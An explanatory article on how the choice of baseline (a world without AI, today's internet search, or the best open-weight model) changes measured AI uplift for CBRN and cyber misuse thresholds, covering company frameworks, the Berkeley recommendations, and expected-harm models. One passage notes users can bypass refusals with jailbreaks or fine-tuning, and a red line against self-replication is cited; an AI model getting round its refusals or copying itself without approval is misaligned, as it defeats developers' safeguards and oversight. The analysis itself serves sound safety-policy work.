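# Choosing the Baseline for Measuring AI Uplift in Intolerable Misuse Thresholds

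## What uplift is and why it needs a baseline

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. AI developers measure it because a chatbot that helps a student with biochemistry may also help someone who wants to make a nerve agent, and many developers have promised to withhold a model or strengthen its safeguards if that help becomes too great. Measuring an increase requires a baseline, which is the tools, information or state of the world that the attacker would otherwise have had. Developers and researchers use three in particular: a world without modern AI, the internet without a chatbot, and the best model that anyone can download. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model exceeds a developer's limit.

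### The Seoul commitments

The promise dates from 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of an AI summit held by the United Kingdom and South Korea in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

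In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the companies each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model had breached a threshold and how close it had come. They could continue developing or deploying a model only if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, stayed below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

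As the summit closed, twenty-seven nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk that AI could help people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The commitments let companies define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model will be used, or other factors, provided that someone can assess whether the model has breached it. They name no baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the policies it covered tied capability thresholds to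 stronger security for the model's weights (its trained parameters), measures against misuse, and conditions for halting development or deployment.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability. Meta has given "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an ability that could matter in a biological weapons scenario, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, which combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. The research summary *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

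*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why one might prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds. Regulation is meant to limit harm to society, and a single unit such as expected deaths allows a company to treat cyberattacks and biological attacks consistently. The paper's main objection is that risk is hard to estimate in practice. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgment. The knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and with what means. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. However, a capability test does not by itself express risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk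 Management* (2026) also cautions.

An uplift threshold lies somewhere between the two. It concerns what people manage to do with the model, which is closer to harm than a score on a question-and-answer test. But it leaves out how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how many people a successful attempt would harm. Two models with identical uplift can carry quite different risks if one has a hundred times as many users, or if only one developer monitors use.

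### Marginal risk and total risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds over a baseline. Total risk is the whole risk in the world, whichever models contribute to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1.0% without a model and 1.2% with it. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points and the total risk is 1.2%.

For dangers that existed before AI and that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually refer to marginal risk. Using marginal risk also helps with measurement. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so their absolute probability is very hard to estimate, but Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can still be informative when the absolute figures are uncertain. For a wholly new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the choice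 between marginal and total risk hardly matters at first, because the risk without AI is zero and the two are therefore equal.

The difficulty in measuring uplift is choosing the baseline to subtract. Koessler and colleagues noted that for many AI risks nobody had settled whether the baseline includes current AI systems, and if it does, whether it includes the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. They asked for a clear definition but did not supply one. A year later the Frontier Model Forum still called the matter an open question.

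Part of the confusion is about terminology. The Forum contrasts "marginal risk assessments", which look at what a model adds to the present ecosystem, with "static historical standards" tied to a point in time. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, use "marginal risk" for both and distinguish them by the baseline. The broader usage is more convenient, because a comparison with the world of 2023 also measures a difference in risk. But it means that a company that reports a "low marginal risk" tells its readers very little unless it also states the baseline.

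### Uplift as a subtraction

Uplift has the same structure as marginal risk, with a person's performance in place of the probability of harm:

U = S(model) − S(baseline)

S(model) is the score of people who work on a task with the model, and S(baseline) is the score of comparable people who have only the baseline tools. The score can be a success probability, estimated from the share of participants who complete the task, and U is then in percentage points. It can also be a rating that experts give the plans or protocols participants produce, and U is then in points on the experts' scale. A threshold written for one kind of score does not apply to the other.

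The subtraction isolates the model's effect only if everything else matches: the task, the time allowed, the incentives and the people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers replace the loose label "human uplift study" with four specifics: which AI system, which human outcome, which population, and which counterfactual, meaning the baseline. The population needs to be chosen as carefully as the baseline, since a model that teaches a novice basic laboratory technique may offer nothing to a trained virologist. The same guidelines note that researchers who study workplace performance also use the term "uplift", without implying danger. In work on misuse thresholds, the outcome is always a step towards serious harm.

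One could also divide the scores instead of subtracting them, and the two methods can rank the same results in opposite order. Suppose a model raises the success rate on task A from 2% to 8% and on task B from 40% to 60% (these figures are also invented). The difference is larger for B, at 20 percentage points compared with 6 for A. The ratio is larger for A, because success became four times as likely on A but only one and a half times as likely on B.

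Whether the difference or the ratio matters depends on how the tasks relate to harm. If A and B are separate attacks of equal severity, and a thousand people attempt each, the model produces 60 extra successes at A and 200 at B, so the difference ranks them correctly. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If A and B are instead successive steps of one attack, and success at each is independent, the ratio ranks them correctly because the probabilities of the steps multiply. The chance of completing both steps is 0.8% without help, 3.2% with help on A alone, and 1.2% with help on B alone.

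The ratio is harder to defend with expert ratings, because a plan rated 60 out of 100 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one rated 30. Even subtraction assumes that a step from 30 to 40 means as much as a step from 50 to 60, which the raters may not have intended. It is also easy to confuse uplift in percent with uplift in points. From a baseline of 38, an uplift of 25 percent gives a score of 47.5, while an uplift of 25 points gives 63.

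### The three baselines

The no-AI baseline is what people could do without modern AI systems. Since a world without those systems no longer exists, developers usually approximate it with the technology of a particular date. Chen and Alaga, who call this a "pre-AI" baseline, give 2023-level technology as their example. People in this comparison still have textbooks, journals and the search engines of the time. The baseline is fixed because later releases can't change it.

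The search baseline is what people can do today with the internet but without a chatbot. Experimenters find it convenient because they can give it to a control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, says the common design gives one group AI tools and the other basic internet access without AI assistance. Some companies have written the search baseline into policy. Amazon's February 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The search baseline shifts somewhat over time because search engines now build AI into their results and AI-written text is spreading across the web. A control group searching today may therefore get some AI help without opening a chatbot.

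The open-model baseline is what people can do with the most capable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It is one kind of "post-AI" baseline, Chen and Alaga's term for a comparison that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Microsoft's February 2025 framework considers a model's uplift over "currently available open-weights models," among other things. Open models get separate treatment because, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. An open model's capabilities therefore remain available to attackers, and each stronger open release raises the baseline.

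There are others. Williams and colleagues list unaided human performance, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

### Two questions, and an example

Much of the disagreement over baselines comes from people asking different questions. One question is how far AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do. A health ministry that wants to know how many more people could now attempt a biological attack has to compare the present with a world without AI. The other question is what difference the release of one particular model makes. A developer deciding whether to launch a model has to compare the world after the launch with the world as it would be without it, which includes every model that attackers can already obtain. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test for causation, which here would mean asking whether the harm would have occurred without the model.

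Both questions are reasonable, but problems arise when a threshold does not specify which one it is about. Chen and Alaga found that developers were inconsistent in specifying their baseline.

In this invented example, experts rate how workable attack plans are on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparable groups of novices write the plans with different tools. Plans written without AI, using the internet of some years ago, average 30. Plans written with today's internet search average 38, because search results now include AI summaries and new material has been published. The average is 54 with the best open model and 62 with a new model that a company wants to release. The company's policy treats an uplift of 25 points or more as intolerable unless safeguards reduce it.

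| Baseline | Baseline score | Uplift of the new model (score 62) | Verdict at 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 32 | Over the threshold |
| Internet search today | 38 | 24 | Under it by one point |
| Best open model | 54 | 8 | Far under it |

Every row has the same model, participants and policy wording. The verdict with internet search as the baseline is also fragile, since expert raters might easily differ by a single point.

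Because uplift is a difference, the gaps between successive baselines add up. Of the 32 points that separate the new model from a world without AI, 8 come from changes in internet search, 16 from moving from search to the best open model, and the last 8 from the new model itself. The full 32 points measure the uplift from AI as a whole, and the last 8 measure the uplift from this release, provided attackers know about the open model and can run it. A company could truthfully report either number. If it and its rivals each report only the uplift from their own releases, each model can look safe while the total keeps growing.

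One can also express the threshold as the score at which a model would cross it. For a limit of 25 points, that score is 55 with the no-AI baseline, 63 with the internet search baseline, and 79 with the best open model as the baseline. This last score rises whenever someone publishes a better open model.

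## The Berkeley recommendation and its comparison cases

In February 2025 Raman and colleagues, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposed the same 25-point limit as in that invented example as a sign that a model's help with weapons of mass destruction has become intolerable. Their paper covers eight categories of risk, from cyberattacks to discrimination and job losses, and draws on a roundtable and a workshop they held in late 2024. They wanted thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because a policy meant to prevent catastrophes has to start before there is much evidence. Few academic proposals explain in as much detail how an evaluator should reach a verdict, and the paper is most detailed on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

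### The threshold and its tests

The CBRN threshold contains no numbers. A model crosses it when it is "substantially more useful than baseline sources" at providing information, planning and practical support for the malicious use of CBRN weapons. The baseline sources are internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals, none of which is an AI model.

The threshold concerns usefulness, so it leaves out the probability of an attack. Raman and colleagues accept that a novice's knowledge of weapons might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of getting the materials, but doubt that anyone can estimate such chances well. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is about 23 times the bottom, and critics still contested the assumptions behind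 it. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend uplift studies, with a conservative threshold to make up for the missing probability estimates.

To turn "substantially" into numbers, the paper offers several tests. They apply to each stage of an attack, and a model that fails at any relevant stage presents an intolerable risk. The right test depends on how the evaluators keep score:

- If they estimate an attacker's probability of success, given that the attacker tries, the model fails when it raises that probability by at least 25 percentage points.
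- If experts rate attack plans for accuracy, completeness or another technical quality on a scale from 0 to 100, the model fails when a rating rises by at least 25 points.
- If the scores are of some other kind and evaluators compare them with the performance of human experts, the model fails when it takes non-experts at least halfway to expert level, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

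The paper writes "25%" but means an absolute increase, in points. For the halfway test, let N be the score of non-experts with the baseline tools, E the score of experts, and M the score of non-experts with the model. The model fails if

M − N ≥ (E − N) / 2 and M − N ≥ 10.

With N at 20 and E at 80, a model fails once M reaches 50, the halfway point. If experts score only 34, the halfway point is 27, but the 10-point condition raises the limit to 30. Without that condition, a model could fail on a task at which experts barely outperform novices.

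The halfway test is stricter than a 25-point limit whenever experts and non-experts are less than 50 points apart. In the earlier example, the new model (62) stayed within the 25-point limit over internet search (38) by one point. If experts would have scored 80, the halfway point is 59, and the model fails the halfway test. A company that chooses how to score its study therefore also partly chooses which limit its model has to meet.

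Testing stage by stage can also miss how gains compound across an attack. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A model that raises each chance to 70% adds 20 percentage points per stage, which is within the limit. The chance of completing the whole attack nearly quadruples, from about 6% to 24%, but this 18-point increase is also within the limit.

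Raman and colleagues call their numbers provisional. They chose 25 points to match Anthropic's "yellow line" for evaluating Claude 3 Opus, which they describe as a 25-point increase in accuracy, rather than deriving the figure from an estimate of harm. Anthropic's "red line" was the point at which a non-expert reaches expert level. Anthropic called that a substantial lowering of barriers. Raman and colleagues would call it severe, and they conclude that the company tolerated more risk than they recommend.

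### Detectable, substantial and severe

The paper distinguishes three sizes of effect. A detectable effect is one that a good evaluation can pick up, such as a 10% increase in the accuracy of plans. A substantial effect is larger, and the tests above quantify it. A severe effect lets a non-expert perform like an expert.

Raman and colleagues don't want every detectable effect to count as intolerable. A large enough study can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter, and a company that expected punishment for finding one would have a reason to run worse studies. They want small effects to prompt more testing and more work on safeguards. They set the intolerable-risk threshold at "substantial", which leaves a margin of safety before "severe".

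The paper gives several reasons for the margin. Evaluators may not draw out everything a model can do. Users can get around its refusals with carefully written prompts (jailbreaks) or remove them by training the model further (fine-tuning). And a developer that has released a model's weights cannot monitor how people use them. The paper therefore recommends that some thresholds ignore safeguards, which is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which take safeguards into account.

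The paper is inconsistent about what should happen at the substantial level. In the CBRN case study, a model that substantially lowers barriers presents an intolerable risk. But a footnote elsewhere uses substantial increases to define a "critical" level of risk, one below intolerable, and according to another passage, crossing some thresholds may call for stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. A developer whose model adds 26 points could cite the case study to justify withholding it, or the other passages to justify releasing it with more monitoring.

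### The average or the upper limit

An uplift study produces an estimate with a margin of error, usually expressed as a confidence interval. Raman and colleagues say evaluators can compare the result with a threshold by checking whether the mean uplift is below it or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. They leave the choice to the developer, but recommend in a footnote that a larger study follow if the interval overlaps the threshold.

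Whether a limit applies to the mean estimate of uplift or to the upper end of its confidence interval can matter as much as the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the control group and 35% of the model group complete a task. With 50 people in each group, the estimated uplift is 15 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32 points. The model would therefore meet a 25-point limit on the mean but not one on the upper end. Bringing the upper end below 25 points would take about 150 people in each group.

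A model whose true uplift is exactly 25 points has an even chance of passing if the threshold is applied to the mean estimate, however many people take part, and about a 2.5% chance if it is applied to the upper end of a 95% interval. Using the upper end also makes imprecise results count against the developer, who has to recruit more people to show that a harmless model is harmless. The upper end fits the paper's reasoning better, given its emphasis on margins of safety.

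### A baseline for each kind of attacker

Raman and colleagues accept internet search "at the outset" as the comparison for attackers with little technical training, who are numerous and would use the web without AI. Most of the experiments they cite make the same comparison.

For skilled attackers, the paper suggests comparing the model with specialist textbooks and other technical documents that are not on the open internet. It also suggests testing whether the model makes it easier to use biological design tools (software for designing molecules such as proteins) or automated laboratories. These comparisons matter most for the worst weapons, such as new or enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A control group restricted to web search would understate what a virologist with access to those textbooks can do without the model, so it would exaggerate the uplift from a model that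 only repeats them. A study of novices could entirely miss the uplift from a model that helps a virologist use a design tool.

The paper warns that baselines differ widely between novices and experts, but it gives the same limits for both, which works badly when the baseline is high. Someone who would succeed 80% of the time without the model can gain at most 20 points, so no model could fail the 25-point test for that person and task. The halfway test doesn't help either, because it measures progress towards expert level and this attacker is already there. For skilled attackers, the paper is concerned with harder tasks, such as making a pathogen more dangerous, on which even experts would start from a low score.

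The baseline also has no date. Raman and colleagues note that Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to the information on the web in about 2023, but they do not adopt that date or choose another. Elsewhere they describe uplift studies as comparisons with performance "sans AI assistance". An ordinary web search now includes AI summaries, so it no longer meets that description. An evaluator who follows the list of sources would let the control group search as people do today, while one who follows the "sans AI assistance" description would have to remove the AI features.

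### Other language models as a comparison

The paper's position on comparisons with other AI models takes more interpretation. Its general principles say that comparing a new language model with those already available, instead of with the web, could be valuable for assessing the marginal risk of a release. The paper warns against making this the only comparison because the total risk from AI could then grow exponentially, though it predicts this growth without demonstrating it. It is firmest about open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It calls justifying a new open release by comparison with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

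A footnote goes further and says that comparing a new frontier model with every other available model is not appropriate, because models without sufficient safeguards already circulate widely. The limitations section adds that an existing risk nobody has dealt with is no excuse for increasing that risk.

Yet the CBRN case study, after recommending web search and textbooks, says that "these baselines should also consider unmitigated risks from other LLMs" (large language models). This could mean that evaluators should give the control group the best available chatbot, which would cut the new model's uplift in the earlier example from 24 points to 8 and introduce the comparison that the paper warns about. It could also mean that evaluators should report uplift over other models alongside uplift over the web. Or it could mean that they should treat the risks from other models as part of the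 danger, which would be a reason for a stricter threshold.

The sentence refers back to the general principles, which favour the second reading, that other models are an additional comparison and whether a model is over the limit depends on the comparison with non-AI sources. The threshold's own list of sources also supports this reading. Still, a company that wanted to use open models as its baseline could quote the sentence in its defence, and the paper does not say what to do when a model is over the limit on only one of the two comparisons.

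### The Berkeley report on cyberattacks

A year later, the same group reviewed companies' published cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) and criticised the lack of clear baselines. They say that most company frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems, when they should compare it with people or with tools that contain no AI. They argue that this makes growing danger look like normal progress.

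The threshold wordings in their own tables only partly support this. Amazon's comparison with publicly available research and tools could include public AI models. Meta's wording uses human comparisons, namely black-market prices for attacks and the month or more a team of experts would need to find a vulnerability. The wordings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include no comparison. A company may state its baseline elsewhere, as Microsoft does, but judging from these wordings, missing baselines are at least as common as AI baselines.

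Jackson and colleagues also offer a sample threshold, which they concede keeps some of the weaknesses they criticise. A model would cross it if its knowledge, tool use and ease of access shift attackers' methods so far that defenders can't keep up, or if the threat landscape changes rapidly or dramatically. The threshold does not specify the earlier state from which a shift would be measured.

The Berkeley recommendation is more specific about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. It calls for baselines from before and after the release of popular generative AI. It cites the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, which recorded 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of 311%. Comparing the two dates cannot separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed in those five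 years, or from the incentives criminals already had to expand.

An experiment they cite, by Heiding and colleagues, isolates the effect better. In it, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for traditional phishing messages. The uplift is therefore 42 percentage points for a criminal who would otherwise send traditional messages, and roughly zero for a criminal who could hire an expert.

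The report's main proposal, a Bayesian network, would make subtracting the baseline less important. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as the quality of AI-written messages and the rate at which defences catch them, linked by probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. It could estimate total risk, such as the probability that phishing has reached a state labelled "intolerable" given all the AI tools already in use. Analysts could still find a new model's marginal risk by running the network with and without that model. The authors illustrate the method but do not present a validated network, and they acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce. They also object to yes-or-no thresholds, a criticism that also applies to the 25-point tests in their earlier paper.

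### Consultations and red lines

Most other proposals from outside industry focus on who should set thresholds and whether they should be binding. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) presented the Berkeley recommendations to a general audience and argued that independent bodies should help set thresholds as well as check them. They mention the margin of safety but not the choice of baseline.

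From September to December 2024, a coalition that included The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, ran public consultations ahead of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, reports that more than 11,000 citizens and 200 experts took part. The final report, *Citizens and Experts Unite*, found strong support for "clear thresholds for oversight", a phrase that does not specify a baseline. Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society later asked 44 civil-society organisations to rank ten ways of governing AI, and legally binding "red lines" were among the most strongly supported. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* calls for international standards like those in nuclear power and aviation.

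If a threshold doesn't specify a baseline, a company can choose the most flattering comparison after seeing the results. One open question in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the Paris summit, is how to make thresholds harder to game.

The red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, come closer to an uplift threshold. Their March 2024 statement from Beijing says that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, but it gives no number for "substantially" and no baseline for the increase. Some people could design such weapons before AI existed, so this red line cannot be applied until someone decides what people could have done without the system. The statement also says that no system should be able to copy or improve itself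 without human approval and help. That red line needs no baseline, because an evaluator only has to establish whether the system can do it.

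## A world without AI as the baseline

Developers and researchers construct the no-AI baseline in two ways. They can imagine an attacker with the tools that existed at some past date, such as 2021. Or they can model a whole society in which neither attackers nor defenders use AI, and estimate how much harm would occur there in a year.

The results can differ because a baseline of 2021 tools excludes every advance since then, not just AI. Scientists have since published new research, and manufacturers have released new laboratory equipment. A novice who benefits from these would have done so without AI, but a comparison with 2021 tools counts the benefit as uplift from AI. A modeller who removes only AI doesn't count it, but has more to estimate. A dated set of tools determines what one attacker could do, while a model of society has to include how many people attack, how often they try and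 how well their targets defend themselves.

### Dates in company frameworks

Chen and Alaga reviewed safety policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found that developers are inconsistent about their baselines. They also worried about a shift from pre-AI baselines to post-AI ones, which include the AI models already available and can hide growth in total risk.

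A date does not always show whether a developer's baseline includes AI. Chen and Alaga treat 2023-level technology as pre-AI. Williams and colleagues, citing the same paper, describe a comparison with the AI models available in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, so the two readings differ by whatever help GPT-4 could provide. Language models were available even in 2021, since OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3 from 2020.

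OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest date for the baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted by METR. "Unlimited access" makes the baseline fairly strong. It assumes a novice who can read every subscription journal and use every commercial database, which few real novices could do in 2021, so the measured uplift is smaller than it would be over a typical person's resources. The date applies only to this threshold. For the "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI describes what the model can do or help an expert do, without a comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two cyber thresholds also lack a comparison.

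OpenAI may soon change this wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*.

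Google DeepMind defines its baseline by removing generative AI rather than by choosing a year. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its uplift to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". METR's excerpt gives the baseline in square brackets as one without generative AI, and Anterola and colleagues list the same comparison for the cyber threshold. This baseline is closer to a modelled world than to the set of tools available on a given date. It excludes only generative AI, so older machine learning, such as spam filters, remains part of it.

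Anthropic's position has become less clear. Its October 2024 policy referred to information on the web in about 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum describes this as a fixed baseline for assessing a model before adding safeguards. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic instead calls for a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm, as Anterola and colleagues quote it. The quoted thresholds give no year from which to measure the increase. A new model might produce a large increase compared with the web of 2023 but almost none compared with the chatbots already on sale.

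| Framework | Baseline in the biological and chemical thresholds | Baseline in the cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Tools available in 2021 at "High"; none stated at "Critical" | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A world without generative AI | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | An "increase", with no year | No cyber threshold |

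### The laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The clause that METR reproduces leaves the choice of baseline to the developer. Anterola and colleagues report that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks as those that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model could contribute materially to an attack that the attacker would otherwise have carried out with another tool, so this definition is not a but-for test and does not select a baseline.

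The Californian definition also contains an exclusion that comes closer to setting a baseline without AI. It leaves out the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a web page, but not to a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model, which implies a comparison with non-AI sources. However, the exclusion has no date, so a web page published next year would count, and it is unclear whether a page written by a chatbot counts. In practice, the implied baseline is closer to today's internet without a chatbot than to the world of 2021. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not excuse a model that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed, if no public source offers similar help.

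The company's own baseline still matters legally because, as Anterola and colleagues note, SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. The 2021 date in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore binds the company in California only to the extent that the separate document adopts it.

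### Expected harm with and without AI

Researchers who model a world without AI usually measure harm as a yearly average, called expected harm. For one kind of attack it is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the share that succeed, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between two such estimates, summed over all the kinds of attack:

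ΔE[H] = Σ (E[H with AI] − E[H baseline])

AI can raise any of the three factors. It could bring in more attackers, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let attackers reach richer victims.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine cyber models of this kind, from simple phishing to attacks on infrastructure. Their baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI, and they estimated it from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For one scenario, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark score. They also used language models to imitate experts and produce estimates at scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The experts disagreed much more about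 quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a single model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, 12% of which succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

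That figure includes only the extra attempts and leaves out any help AI gives existing attackers. If the original 80 million attempts also began to succeed 12% of the time, the subtraction would give $35.2 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly creates new attackers or also helps existing ones.

Across all ten kinds of attack the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model over the internet. The authors then vary both the baseline and the way in which people get access:

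| Access to the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Online, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
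| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Each row rises in proportion to the baseline because the model treats AI-enabled crime as a percentage of existing crime, about 13.6% for unrestricted online use. The added harm from unrestricted use exceeds the $1 billion in California's law at all three baselines, and would do so even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. The size of the baseline has more effect on how good the safeguards must be. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 7% of unrestricted use at the lowest baseline, 1.5% at the middle one and 0.7% at the highest.

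These numbers illustrate a method and are not forecasts. Apart from the worldwide total, the inputs are mostly the authors' own illustrative values. The authors chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the multipliers that separate one kind of access from another. The $1 billion comparison is also loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. The authors warn that a figure above $1 billion on this measure does not mean the legal limit has been exceeded.

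Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological weapons. They know of no validated test that covers every stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and attacks are so rare that past incidents provide almost no baseline.

### Why developers might want a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline keeps the limit in the same place. In the earlier invented example, the limit stays at a score of 55 no matter what other companies release. A developer can plan for the limit years ahead, and an outsider can compare a result from 2024 with one from 2026. The Frontier Model Forum credits fixed standards with this consistency. Uplift measured from a fixed baseline also includes everything AI has added since the start.

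The same reasoning appears in thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI compares the pace of improvement with that of 2024, and Anterola and colleagues recommend a fixed reference period for a common threshold. They argue that if evaluators kept updating the trend, a steady acceleration would raise the trend along with the results, and no model might ever stand out.

### Estimating a world that no longer exists

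The baseline becomes harder to measure the longer AI is in use. Researchers can no longer recruit novices like those of 2021, because people who take part in experiments today have used chatbots for years. Harm data have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues label their $500 billion figure a "no-AI" baseline, but it comes from an estimate of actual cybercrime published in 2026, when criminals were already using AI.

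Researchers can still approximate a world without AI by reusing the results of control groups from before chatbots became common, if the tasks and participants match, or by restricting a new group to archived sources. They can also work out the direction of the error. If a control group gets some help from AI, its score is too high and the measured uplift is too low. A model that exceeds the limit in such a study would exceed it by more if the control group had no AI, but a model that stays below the limit might still exceed it under those conditions. In the model used by Anterola and colleagues, the error is in the opposite direction. They calculate AI-enabled harm as a percentage of the baseline, so a baseline that already contains AI-enabled crime makes the added harm look larger.

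This is a reason for evaluators to record baselines now for tasks that might matter later, and to keep the materials. It is a weaker reason to give up the comparison, since the estimates can still serve as upper or lower limits. For biological attacks, though, the estimates will rest mainly on judgment whatever evaluators do, and a fixed date should not make them look precise.

### Improved defences

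AI can also help defenders find and repair software flaws or detect fraud. A comparison between attackers with AI and attackers without it leaves out this benefit. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero in their main estimate and acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defences stopped half of this harm, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they stopped all of it, $18.25 billion would remain.

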